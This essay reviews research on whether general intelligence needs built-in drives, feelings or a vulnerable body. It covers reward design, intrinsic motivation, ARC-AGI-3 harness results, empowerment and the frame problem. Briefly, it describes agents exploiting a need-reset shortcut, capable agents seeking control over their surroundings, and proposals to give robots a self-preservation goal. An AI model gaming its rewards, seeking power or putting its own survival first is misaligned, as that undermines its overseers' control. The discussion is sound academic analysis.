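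*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tested whether a model that looks up passages to answer questions needs a bonus for trying new approaches. One version earned a reward only for correct answers, while the other also earned a small bonus for finding a set of passages that no other attempt in the same batch had found. The first version gained more new abilities. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a computer fault stopped the second version after 700 of 1,000 training steps, but it suggests that a model that already tries many approaches gets little from a bonus for trying more.

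*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, introduced a harder test, a set of puzzle games with no instructions or stated goal. The foundation counted each player's moves so that blind trial and error would score badly. It assumed that players would have to choose what to aim for using cues from the game and their "own intrinsic drive". In March 2026 the leading AI systems scored below 1 per cent.

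By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness (the software that connects a model to the games) and 99.9 per cent with a different one. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it needed fewer moves than the median human on 96 per cent of levels. It did this by turning each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and using them to plan.

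In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) objects that the top score depended on the harness, the software surrounding the model, and notes that ARC Prize revised five of its figures after publishing them. Both points matter for comparing models, but the second harness helped by preserving the model's earlier reasoning, not by rewarding novelty. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar improvement in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from keeping its reasoning and condensing long histories.

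Other software improved results by changing how models investigate. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33 per cent on the public games without this software, and GPT-5.6 models scored 95.35 per cent with it.

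These results are strong evidence against the idea that a creature must feel curiosity to find its way around an unfamiliar world. They are weaker evidence against the need for a built-in tendency to seek new information, because training might have given the models one. The models also learned from the writings of curious people, so they may be relying on the results of human curiosity without having any themselves.

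### What a machine would need instead

The functions that curiosity, pain and boredom serve don't support the strongest claim for their necessity, which is that no general intelligence could exist without them. Each feeling has several functions, and other mechanisms can perform the ones that matter for learning.

A machine that can't calculate everything still needs some way to tell, with little computation, what to investigate, whether it is damaged and when to stop repeating itself. Building this in may be much easier than leaving the machine to work it out, especially if it begins with little knowledge. A strong enough novelty bonus can even count as a drive. How many such drives a machine needs depends partly on which reward function works best for a learner with limited time and knowledge. But the machine wouldn't have to enjoy discovering things, suffer when it fell or feel bored.

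## Why a limited learner may need built-in drives

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, found that a simulated learner rewarded only for eating can eat less over its life than one also rewarded for quenching its thirst or opening boxes, even though the extra rewards could distract it from finding food. This result is the strongest technical argument for giving machines something like evolved drives. It doesn't rely on humans as an example, and later work predicts which machines should benefit.

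### The optimal reward problem

Singh and colleagues separate two scores that AI researchers usually treat as one. A fitness function scores an agent's whole life by the designer's standard, for example by counting its meals. A reward function scores each moment of that life, and the agent learns only from the reward. The optimal reward problem is to find the reward function that gives a particular learner the highest expected fitness:

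*r*⋆ = arg max over *r* ∈ *R* of E[*F*(*h*)], where *M* ∼ *P* and *h* ∼ ⟨*A*(*r*), *M*⟩

Here *A* is the learning agent, and *R* is the set of reward functions the designer could give it. *P* describes how likely the agent is to live in each possible world, and *M* is a world drawn at random from *P*. An agent that learns from reward function *r* in world *M* has a life history *h*, and *F*(*h*) is the fitness of that life. E is the average fitness over worlds and over chance events within each life. "Arg max" picks the reward function that makes this average highest, which is *r*⋆.

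Suppose a dry world and a wet world are equally likely. With one reward function, the agent eats 40 meals in the dry world and 60 in the wet one, an average of 50. With a second, it eats 20 and 70, an average of 45. The designer should choose the first, even though the second does better in the wet world.

In the biological case, reproductive success is *F* and drives such as hunger are part of *r*. Singh and colleagues also count curiosity and play as part of *r*. They cite evidence that having found food by exploring in the past isn't the only reason animals explore.

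If *R* includes a reward function that copies *F*, then by definition the best reward function in *R* does at least as well as the copy. Only experiments can show whether another reward function does better, and why.

### Food, water and boxes

The first experiment used a simulated world of 36 squares, with walls dividing it into four rooms. One corner always had food and another always had water. These corners differed from world to world, so no agent could be born knowing where to go. Eating relieved hunger for one step. Drinking relieved thirst for longer, with a 10 per cent chance at each later step that thirst would return. A thirsty agent couldn't eat.

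An agent gained one point of fitness for each step on which it wasn't hungry, and nothing for drinking. It lived for 75,000 steps and kept a table of how much reward it expected from each action in each situation. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each with its own values for the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The best one was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
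| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Many reward functions did better than any that depended on hunger alone, and all of the better ones penalised thirst. The best one gave a hungry agent 0.04 less reward per step when it was also thirsty. The bottom row matters less for thirst because the agents were hungry nearly all the time.

The thirst penalty probably helps because this kind of learner passes information back only one step at a time. If it gets a reward only for eating, it can't learn that drinking is useful until it has walked from the water to the food and eaten. The benefit then has to spread back through its table, square by square, over many trips. With the penalty, its first drink raises its reward from −0.05 to −0.01.

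Fitness also depended on the size of the penalty. It peaked at a penalty of 0.04, and only a narrow range of penalties led to higher fitness than no penalty. Some reward functions kept agents free of thirst much more of the time, but those agents ate too little.

In a second experiment, food was inside closed boxes and escaped unless the agent ate it immediately after opening one. In one version, the boxes held no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so nothing the agent did could raise its fitness during that time. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions. The best one gave a hungry agent a reward of −0.01 instead of −0.05 when a box was half open, so agents spent the first half of their lives learning to open boxes, which would probably have looked like play to an observer. When food appeared, they could collect it at almost full speed, while agents rewarded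 only for eating still had to learn how.

These experiments show that rewarding something in addition to a designer's goal can serve that goal better than rewarding the goal alone. The worlds are tiny, however. The search also considered only rewards that depended on hunger, thirst or the state of the boxes, so another kind of reward might have worked better still.

### Which limits the drives make up for

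A learner with unlimited time would presumably work out the value of water without a thirst penalty. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested whether the benefits of such built-in rewards and penalties come from the learner's limits.

In the first experiment, a simulated bird lives in a grid of nine squares with three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of another. The bird can see the worm but can plan only a limited number of steps ahead. If the worm is beyond that limit, none of the plans the bird considers leads to food, so the bird has no reason to prefer one direction to another.

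Sorg and colleagues added a reward for actions the bird hadn't taken recently. If the bird last took an action in a given place *c* steps ago, taking it there again earns a bonus proportional to 1 − 1/*c*. That expression is 0 for an action taken one step ago, 0.5 for two steps and 0.99 for a hundred. The bonus makes the bird search systematically. In some cases, a bird with the bonus ate at least as many worms as a bird without it that could plan two steps further ahead.

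The bonus made no difference at either extreme of planning ability. A bird that can't plan at all acts at random whatever its rewards are, while one that can plan eight steps ahead can find a route to the worm from anywhere in this world, so it needs only a reward for eating.

Planning far ahead is less useful if the bird misunderstands its world. In three more experiments, the bird could plan as far as it liked but had some other limit. In one, it couldn't see the worm until it reached it, and had no memory of which corridors it had already checked. In another, it couldn't tell apart two squares in a dark room. In a third, a fan blew it away from the worm, but the bird assumed that its movements didn't depend on where the worm was. The figures are worms eaten per 10,000 steps:

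| Limit | Reward for eating only | Best reward found | Comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can't see the worm | 0.09 | 745 | 1,153 |
| Can't tell dark squares apart | 138 | 895 | 903 |
| Misunderstands the wind | 335 | 806 | 826 |

The comparison agent doesn't have the limit, except in the dark-room world, where it is the best agent that avoids the room. In the first world, a bird rewarded only for eating did far worse than one that moved at random, which ate about 60 worms.

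In the dark-room and windy worlds, the best reward functions penalised places where the bird's predictions kept failing and added a small bonus for things it had rarely tried. The bird learned to take the longer route. The reward function that was best in one of these worlds also worked well in the other, as did a version with rounded numbers. So some drives don't need the fine tuning that the thirst penalty did.

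Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would never gain from goals other than its designer's. They demonstrate this only in one small world, where planning eight steps ahead works as well as planning forever. No machine can plan without limit in the real world, so every real machine might gain from built-in drives, though a very capable one might gain little.

This evidence supports the weaker form of the necessity claim, that general intelligence is hard to build without drives. But a designer can sometimes remove the learner's limit instead of adding a drive. With the best drive, the bird that couldn't see the worm ate 745 worms, while an agent that kept track of where it had already looked ate 1,153.

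The results also suggest that a machine's most useful drives would differ from ours, because they depend on what the machine does badly. For example, a bonus that discourages searching the same corridor twice helps a bird that forgets where it has been, but a machine that has a complete record of its movements and can use it would need that bonus much less.

### Evolving the drives

Singh and colleagues found their reward functions by trying thousands of them. In a 1991 simulation, David Ackley and Michael Littman instead let a population evolve its own standards of what was good. *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* (Mitchell and Forrest, 1993) describes a grid with food, predators and hiding places, where each agent had two small neural networks. An evaluation network scored the agent's situation and stayed fixed during the agent's life. An action network determined its moves. If a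 move led to a situation with a higher score, the agent became more likely to make that move again.

In Ackley and Littman's simulation, agents that collected enough energy could reproduce, and those that starved or met a predator died. The agents weren't given a fitness score. Offspring inherited the evaluation network and the starting state of the action network, with mutations.

Populations with both evolution and learning survived longest on average. Those with only learning came close, and those with only evolution did much worse. In early generations, agents consistently inherited an evaluation network that judged being near food to be good, and they used it to learn to approach food. Later generations inherited the habit of approaching food, so this inborn drive mattered less and began to vary from one agent to another. Ackley and Littman saw this as a form of the Baldwin effect, in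 which a species comes to inherit behaviour that its ancestors had to learn.

The original paper didn't report statistical tests and left out many of its settings. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the simulation and ran 4,000 trials of each kind. They also tried agents that used short lists of if-then rules instead of neural networks. The table gives the average number of steps a population survived, with a maximum of 2,000:

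| | Neural networks | Lists of rules |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 | 1,277 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 1,149 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 1,013 |

Agents that moved at random survived for 864 steps. Adding evolution to learning extended the survival of agents with neural networks by only about 60 steps, while replacing the networks with lists of rules extended it by about 200. But evolution has little time to work in 2,000 steps, and Ackley and Littman described effects that appeared after more than three million. The new results are therefore weak evidence about how much evolved drives would help in the long run.

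Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, argue that every learner needs at least one innate standard for judging whether a change in its behaviour is an improvement. An animal may learn such a standard, but only by using an earlier one, so at least one must be innate to avoid an infinite regress.

This argument seems sound, but it does not establish a need for hunger, fear and curiosity. One standard is enough to stop the regress, and it can be as simple as the prediction error in a language model's training. Batali and Grundy's simulations give some reason to want a more elaborate standard. Their agents could not directly sense their own health or energy, and had to evolve a sense of which of sixteen situations were good for them. Some populations evolved fairly accurate judgements with systematic distortions, and these distortions often improved the agents' behaviour.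 The thirst penalty is a similar distortion, since water has no direct effect on fitness.

### Learned rewards since 2010

Trying every reward function is practical only in very small worlds. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes how later researchers evolved reward functions as small programs or used more structured searches. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis improved the reward function during the agent's life by repeatedly changing it in whichever direction raised the designer's score. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) uses a similar method to learn a reward function over many whole lifetimes. The learned rewards also worked for other kinds of agents and after changes in how the environment responded to actions.

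Language models can now write reward functions too. The system in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) also uses a description of the task to work out how to measure success. *RDA* (2026) scores a reward function by how well the trained agent's behaviour matches a text or video instruction. Both still search for a reward that produces the behaviour someone wants, but that reward doesn't have to resemble an animal's drive.

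*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a research agenda, finds that each existing general-purpose drive has characteristic ways of failing, but that some might make up for one another's weaknesses. If so, a machine that relies on such drives may do better with several than with one.

Two studies from November 2026 tested drives modelled on bodily needs. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) gave simulated agents needs to see something new, pick something up and open a door. The needs could grow over time, and relieving them earned a reward. The main task was to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and agents learned it in 71 of 80 runs. When Metoyer added an action that reset every need to zero, agents learned the task in only 2 of 80 runs.

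The agent could have earned more reward by completing the task than by giving up on it. Each of the three needs started at 0.5, and the reward for relief was the drop in the sum of their squares. Relief could therefore earn at most 3 × 0.5² = 0.75 in total, however often the agent pressed reset. In every layout Metoyer checked, an agent could earn more than 1.4 by pressing reset once or twice and also completing the task, but the learning method failed to find this solution. In one version of the task, subtracting 0.1 from the reward for each press made the agent learn again in every run.

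Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, then tested whether an automated search would find more robust drives. Two search methods set the strengths of four needs: seeing new views, picking things up, dropping them, and operating doors or boxes. On a puzzle that the search hadn't used, agents did better with the best reward from one method than with a reward for the task alone, a novelty bonus or the best reward from the other method. But they solved the puzzle in only 4 of 20 runs, while agents with a hand-designed reward for picking up keys and opening locked doors solved it in all 20.

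The search also did not protect agents from the reset action, which was not available during the search. On one of the original puzzles, adding the action cut the average success rate during training from 0.83 to 0.14, lower than that of agents without any drives.

The human taste for sugar has a similar weakness. A general intelligence would meet many situations its drives were not tuned for, so it would need a way to recognise when a drive had stopped being useful.

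### Designs with needs built in

Some researchers start with drives and build the rest of a mind around them. In the PSI theory of the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner, a mind regulates a set of needs, including bodily needs such as energy and needs for certainty, competence and company. The state of these needs also affects how the mind works, including how much detail it takes in and how easily it switches goals. Dörner's group used the theory to control simulated vehicles that had to find fuel and water on an island.

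Joscha Bach, a cognitive scientist, developed the theory into an architecture called MicroPsi, which he described in *Principles of Synthetic Intelligence* (2009). The programs show that needs can organise an agent's behaviour in a small world, but not that a general intelligence must work this way.

Stan Franklin's group at the University of Memphis developed LIDA from IDA, a program for finding US Navy sailors their next jobs. LIDA is an architecture that repeats a short cycle of perceiving, attending and acting. Feelings, which in LIDA include emotions, provide its motivation and affect what it learns. Researchers have used parts of LIDA to reproduce findings from psychology experiments, such as reaction times. These results support LIDA as a model of human thinking, but they provide little evidence about whether a different kind of mind would need feelings.

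In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), the computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed a machine that predicts the results of its actions and chooses the actions it expects to cause the least discomfort. An "intrinsic cost" module would measure this discomfort as a single number, rather like pain or hunger. Designers would fix this module in advance, and the machine couldn't change it by learning. A separate module would learn to predict future discomfort. LeCun didn't report a complete working machine.

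LeCun wanted the intrinsic cost fixed partly to stop the machine's behaviour from drifting in bad directions. Metoyer's results suggest fixing it may not be enough. The agents couldn't change their reward function either, but the reset action changed the needs that the function measured.

A more recent proposal, *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (Mikeda and Goertzel, 2026), replaces bodily needs with needs that arise in conversation. It suggests that an agent should regulate things such as its competence, its uncertainty, its relationship with the user and its compliance with ethical limits, rather than maximise them, just as a healthy body regulates its temperature. If a user arrives in distress, the agent's need to care for the user rises sharply, and the agent then considers actions such as offering sympathy, suggesting a breathing exercise or staying silent.

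The agent compares actions by multiplying the scores for the considerations in favour of each one and taking a root, so that one strength can't hide a serious weakness. If a reply scores 0.9 for clarity and 0.1 for kindness, the ordinary average is 0.5, but this method gives √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3. Strong objections reduce the score further. For example, an ethical objection of 0.9 multiplies it by 1 − 0.9, leaving 0.03.

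Mikeda and Goertzel say their design is not "a complete implemented system" and report no experiments. They also note that most conversational agents rely on language models without any explicit system of needs. An agent can therefore converse without such a system, though adding one might improve its conversation. A fair test would compare the same language model with and without the added needs.

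### Byrnes and Cannell on which drives are unavoidable

*Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), a series of essays by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, discusses machines that would learn much as a human brain does. Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. One part, which includes the cortex, acquires nearly all its knowledge during a person's life. The other, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely built in and supplies the innate drives that steer this learning. Byrnes thinks a brain-like AI would need some equivalent of both.

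But Byrnes doesn't think a brain-like AI would need every human drive. He expects developers to include something like curiosity, because the AI wouldn't become generally intelligent without it. He thinks human social instincts, such as those behind friendship and guilt, depend on particular innate circuitry, so an AI would have them only if its designers worked out how to write them in. Developers could also give it a drive that no animal has, such as one to increase a company's bank balance.

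On this view, raising an AI in a kind family wouldn't be enough to make it kind. A kitten raised in a loving household can learn a lot about the people there, but it doesn't develop human social instincts.

Jacob Cannell, who also writes about brain-like AI, puts more emphasis on drives that almost any capable learner would share. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), he argues that curiosity and seeking control over one's surroundings are nearly unavoidable, because both help with almost any long-term goal. One measure of such control is called empowerment, which is how much an agent's actions can influence what it later observes.

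In a simple world without chance events, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different situations the agent can bring about. An agent that can step in any of four directions across an open field has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment over its next move. In a corridor with walls on two sides, it can go forwards, go back or stay where it is, which gives about 1.6 bits. If someone locks it in a cupboard where it can't move, it has none. An agent that sought empowerment would avoid places where it could get trapped and look for things that gave it more options, such as keys, whatever its other goals were.

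The two writers agree about curiosity but differ over how much of motivation comes from such general drives. Cannell's argument is a good reason to expect capable agents to seek control, but, as with self-protection, they could do so without a built-in drive. Sorg and colleagues' experiments suggest that a strong planner could work out the value of control from its main goal, while a weaker one might need a separate reward. A weak planner also couldn't calculate empowerment exactly, so it would need a proxy that is easier to compute, which could fail in unfamiliar places as Metoyer's drives did.

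Byrnes's claim about curiosity is also open to question, because Go-Explore relied on its programmers' rules for exploring instead of a reward for novelty. If "curiosity" includes rules like these, his claim is more plausible, but it no longer implies that an AI needs anything much like the human drive.

His argument about social instincts is stronger. Some very intelligent people seem to feel little guilt or affection, which suggests that general intelligence doesn't depend on those feelings. An agent that only wanted control might cooperate with people while they were useful to it, but that wouldn't make it care about them. Cannell proposes making an AI benevolent by having it increase *other* people's empowerment, but a designer would still have to write that concern for others into its goals.

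## Whether knowing what is relevant requires a living body's needs

A cook who smells smoke looks at the pan, not at the pattern on the tiles. She doesn't first list everything in the kitchen and rule it out item by item. Some biologists and cognitive scientists think that only a living thing can pick out what matters in this way. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The world offers far more facts and possible actions than any agent could examine.
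2. So an intelligent agent must ignore nearly all of them.
3. Only values can tell it what to ignore.
4. Real values come from a body that can fail.
5. So an intelligent agent needs a body that can fail.

This claim is much stronger than the claim that built-in drives help a limited learner. If the argument is sound, no program on an ordinary computer could be intelligent, however well its designers chose its rewards.

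### The frame problem

In 1969 the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the original, narrow frame problem, a difficulty for programs that use formal logic to reason about actions. A programmer who states that painting a door changes its colour must also state that painting doesn't move the door or break the table. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, the program could need nearly 100,000 statements about what stays the same. Logicians have since found more compact ways to state that most things don't change.

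Philosophers use the name "frame problem" for the broader problem of how an agent knows which facts matter. In a story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a robot has to fetch its spare battery from a room where a bomb is about to go off. The battery and the bomb are on the same wagon, and the robot pulls the wagon out without realising that the bomb will come too. Its designers build a second robot that works out the side effects of its actions, but the bomb explodes while the robot is still proving that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. A third robot, built to tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones, blows up while listing thousands of facts to ignore.

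Heylighen uses chess to show the scale of the problem. If a player has about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, there are 30⁶⁰ possible sequences, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Over ten turns, considering only the two most promising moves at each turn reduces the number of sequences to compare from 30¹⁰, or about 590 trillion, to 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

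A chess player who considers only two moves still needs a way to pick out promising ones. Heylighen thinks values provide this, and he defines them broadly as systematic preferences, or criteria for consistently choosing some options over others. The chess program Stockfish looks a limited number of moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches. Its scoring method counts as a value under Heylighen's definition, although Stockfish has no body to protect.

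Values alone can't tell an agent what is relevant. A man who wants his keys also has to remember that he wore a different coat yesterday. The claim that *only* values tell an agent what to ignore is therefore too strong. But it is hard to see how any fact could be relevant to an agent with no preferences, so the argument mainly depends on whether preferences have to come from a body.

### Systems that produce themselves

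The argument that knowing what is relevant requires a living body relies on the biological idea of autopoiesis. A system is autopoietic if it continually produces its own parts. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term, from the Greek for "self-production". A living cell makes the proteins and fats in its membrane, and the membrane holds in the enzymes that help make more of them. If this process stops, the cell dies. A car factory isn't autopoietic, because it makes cars and buys its machines from other firms.

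Homeostasis, which means keeping internal conditions within the limits a system needs, is less demanding. A fridge can regulate its temperature without building its own compressor.

Heylighen thinks that values began with autopoiesis, the process by which an organism keeps producing itself. Whatever helps this process is good for the organism, and whatever threatens it is bad, so a thirsty animal will walk a long way to find water. An AI system has no such process to protect. If the processors in its data centre overheated, it would stop, and the staff would have to restart it. Heylighen doubts that a robot body would change this, because hard, inert parts need little except electricity and are insensitive to most changes around them.

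### Jaeger and Vervaeke on relevance

*Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) defends the whole argument, including the last premise. Co-author John Vervaeke, a cognitive scientist in Toronto, had earlier helped develop a theory of relevance realization, his term for how people find what matters.

Jaeger and colleagues distinguish small worlds, such as chess, where every problem is precisely defined from the start, from large worlds, where clues are scarce and ambiguous and nobody has defined the problem. Jaeger and colleagues argue that programs always work in small worlds that their programmers set up, so they "never even encounter" the problem of relevance.

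Jaeger and colleagues argue that finding what is relevant can't consist entirely of following rules, mainly because each rule would require another rule for when to apply it. Suppose a woman's car won't start, and she knows to check the battery if the fault seems electrical. To apply this rule, she has to notice that the headlights are dim and disregard the song that was on the radio. If she needs a second rule for recognizing that headlights matter and songs don't, she will need a third for when to use the second, and so on. They add that nobody could list in advance everything that might turn out to matter, because relevant things have no single property in common.

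On their account, organisms avoid the regress because they have their own goals, the most basic of which is to stay alive. Even a bacterium distinguishes food from poison and swims accordingly. They think real motivation comes only from being fragile and mortal, so a machine that cannot die or be damaged would have no reason to do anything.

The bacterium is a problem for this argument, however. Jaeger and colleagues say that bacteria acquired their responses through trial and error over countless generations. No bacterium needed a rule for choosing which chemicals to respond to, because selection removed those that responded badly. Gradient descent doesn't need such a rule either, because it adjusts a network until the network responds to whatever features reduce the error. If selection can stop the regress for a bacterium, it is unclear why training couldn't stop it for a network.

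Jaeger and colleagues reply that a programmer still supplies the frame indirectly, by choosing the data and what the program should optimise. This is true, but a fixed input format doesn't determine which parts of the input matter. A person also senses the world through a fixed set of nerve cells that she didn't choose.

Jaeger and colleagues compare their conclusion to Gödel's theorem, which proves that any consistent formal system rich enough to include arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. They accept that a program can imitate parts of relevance realization but argue that it can't imitate all of it. Even if they are right, the missing part might not matter much for any particular task. Organisms also miss some of what is relevant, and Jaeger and colleagues say that an organism's choices only have to be good enough.

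The theory of relevance realization does not have to involve life either. In 2012, Vervaeke and two co-authors published an earlier version that explained relevance as the way an agent divides its limited resources between competing strategies, such as exploring and exploiting. The 2024 paper acknowledges that this version was still computational. Other researchers have since applied the theory to software. *Realize What Matters* (2026) turns it into principles for organising more information than a reasoner can hold in mind at once.

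### Machines that can come to harm

Researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), the neuroscientists Man and Damasio object that this definition doesn't specify whose goals. They think an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should have an overarching goal of its own, self-preservation.

Man and Damasio suggest building robots from soft materials full of sensors. A small cut does little harm to a metal robot, but a soft one could detect a cut in its "skin" and start to repair it. Signals about the robot's internal condition would serve the function that feelings serve in animals. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, Man and Damasio see feelings as the missing ingredient in general intelligence. They hope that a robot concerned for its survival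 would find creative solutions that nobody had programmed. To make such robots safe, they would link each robot's feelings to those of others, giving it something like empathy.

Man and Damasio also believe that advanced thought grew out of the need to regulate the body. Even if human thought began this way, machine thought doesn't have to. Their prediction that vulnerable machines would work better across a range of environments is more useful because researchers can test it.

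### A network with needs

Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, tested a simple version of the idea in software. They trained a small neural network to recognise handwritten digits and let the digits affect its learning rate, the size of the steps in gradient descent. Digits from 5 to 9 could raise the rate, and digits from 0 to 4 could lower it. A network with a badly chosen learning rate learns poorly, so the digits could help or harm it.

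At regular intervals, such as every 100 digits, the network could "ingest" the digit in front of it or reject it. Ingesting a digit changed the network's learning rate, which started at 0.005, by 0.0005. To decide, the program made one trial run of the network on recent examples with the current rate and another with the changed rate. The network ingested the digit if the changed rate gave better accuracy.

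Man and colleagues then made the task unstable by swapping labels. After one swap, for example, every picture of a 0 had the label "nine" and every picture of a 9 had the label "zero". The swap also reversed the effects of those two digits on the network. They varied the number of swaps from none to 500 in each pass through the training images. At 500, a swap came about every 100 digits.

A higher learning rate helps in such conditions because the network has to quickly replace what it has learned. Suppose each example removes 1 per cent of the remaining error caused by a swap. After 100 examples, about 37 per cent of the original error is left. If each example removes 5 per cent, less than 1 per cent is left. When the labels are stable, though, a high learning rate can make the network change too much in response to unusual examples.

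The comparison networks had either a constant learning rate or one that changed at random. Man and colleagues ran each kind 20 times, on handwritten digits and on small pictures of clothes:

| Conditions | Constant learning rate | Network with needs |
|---|---|---|
| No swaps | Most accurate | Slightly less accurate |
| Up to about 10 swaps per pass | Still similar | Only slightly behind |
| 500 swaps per pass | Close to guessing | Continued to improve |

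The network with needs also had the best average accuracy when calm and unstable periods alternated. It raised its learning rate quickly when swaps became frequent but was slow to lower it afterwards.

These results show that a network that regulates its own learning can cope much better with rapid change, but not that vulnerability was the cause. Unlike the two comparison networks, this network could also test a new learning rate before adopting it. An ordinary program that tried a slightly higher and a slightly lower rate every 100 examples might do just as well, even if no digits could harm it.

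The network may also have been less vulnerable than described. In the published outline of the program, the change that takes effect is the one the network predicts from its own reading of the digit, so misreading the digit does it no direct harm. If it misreads a 2 as a 7, it tests a higher rate and adopts that rate if the test goes well.

Man and colleagues point out that they used only two simple sets of pictures, which the network saw repeatedly, and that they didn't compare the network with standard methods that adjust the learning rate automatically. The experiment is evidence that self-regulation can be useful, but the network had no living body, and networks without needs did slightly better when the labels were stable.

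*Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) also proposes basing relevance on internal conditions that a machine must regulate. Software can contain such conditions, as the 2022 network did. Jaeger and colleagues would presumably consider this insufficient, because they criticise attempts to explain goals through homeostatic regulation and require a system that makes its own parts.

### Relevance learned from text

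Heylighen accepts that intelligence needs values but does not accept that they must come from a body. In his view, language models avoid the frame problem because they learn from human writing what tends to matter. Someone who asks a language model how to dry a wet phone gets advice about switching it off, not a discussion of its colour, because people who write about wet phones rarely mention colour.

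The model chooses one token at a time from those that would plausibly come next. It doesn't compare whole answers, because a 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, far too many to examine. A mechanism called attention gives more weight to the earlier words that matter most for predicting the next token. If the owner mentioned three paragraphs ago that the phone fell into seawater, that detail can still affect the advice.

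*ProRAC* (2025) found that models still sometimes lost track of how an action had changed an object, a failure close to the narrow frame problem. Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, asked 13 models to choose a route to a library using ten facts about a city, including a building close to collapse and mimosa in flower. Several commercial models did consistently well, but ten facts are far fewer than a real city would present.

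Heylighen also says that language models have no drive to maintain themselves. If he is right on both points, a system can pick out what is relevant by using preferences learned from text, without a body that can fail, and the last premise is false in the sense the argument depends on. Heylighen concludes that intelligence requires "some in-built valuation mechanism", which is a much weaker requirement than hunger or a fear of death.

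There is another reason to doubt the last premise, even for people. A body's needs can motivate someone to start a task but provide little help in carrying it out. A lawyer looking for a precedent has to ignore thousands of cases and find the two that matter. Her need for food may explain why she took the job, but she judges which cases are relevant by relying on her training and on what she is trying to prove.

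### Heylighen's case against the orthogonality thesis

Heylighen rejects the orthogonality thesis partly because knowledge and values evolved together in animals. He thinks language models also learn facts and values together, from the same texts. If someone asked a very clever model to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible, its design would involve machines and materials but not human flesh, because nothing in ordinary human writing makes using flesh a plausible next step.

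He also argues that an agent with a single overriding goal would run into the frame problem again, because it would have to consider more than any computer could work through. To remove every obstacle to making paperclips, the agent would have to consider hurricanes, termites, rust, software bugs and endless other things, as well as how its solutions interact. For example, replacing wood with metal keeps out termites, but metal rusts.

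This is a good argument against an agent that calculates the perfect plan, but an agent can pursue a single goal without calculating one. A company whose only goal is profit doesn't list every possible obstacle before opening a shop, but relies on experience of what usually goes wrong. A machine whose only goal was to count sand could learn that tides matter to its work and the price of tea doesn't. It might need hundreds of such rules of thumb, but none of them would have to be a goal in itself.

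Heylighen's discussion of safety also counts against his claim that values and knowledge can't be separated. He says developers must train models to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions or blackmail notes, and users sometimes get around this training. A model that writes an effective blackmail note must pick out what would frighten the victim. It can therefore use its knowledge of what is relevant for a purpose that most of the writers it learned from would condemn.

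His account may still correctly describe how language models usually behave. It gives some reason to expect that a model trained on human writing will have more familiar values than Bostrom's sand-counter, but it doesn't show that the sand-counter is impossible.

### Borrowed values and true agents

Defenders of the last premise can reply that a language model gets its values from living beings. People had to care about wet phones before a model could learn what to say about them. Heylighen distinguishes the "acquired preferences" of AI systems from the inherent values of organisms. Jaeger (2023) argues in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* that an algorithm's goals always come from outside, even when its programmers supply them indirectly.

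The model's values did come from living beings, but it can still use them. A geology student learns from a teacher which rocks are worth a second look, and can then find ore that the teacher never saw. The model didn't choose its values, but people didn't choose their hunger or their upbringing either. That origin supports only the historical claim that living beings had to come first, which is true of every machine.

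An AI doesn't always need human examples to learn what is relevant, at least in a small world like chess. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned which positions were promising by playing against itself. Its programmers gave it the rules and the aim of winning, but no human games.

Others reply that a machine may choose well without anything mattering to it. *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) discusses a comparison by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, between human emotion and the value function in reinforcement learning, which estimates how much reward will follow from a situation. Sutskever mentions patients with damage to the front of the brain who deliberate endlessly because nothing matters to them. The paper accepts that a machine can imitate how emotion narrows the options in such decisions, but denies that the machine has what lies behind human emotion. It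 argues that people fear a cliff because they can die, while a machine can calculate the best path but can't care whether it follows that path.

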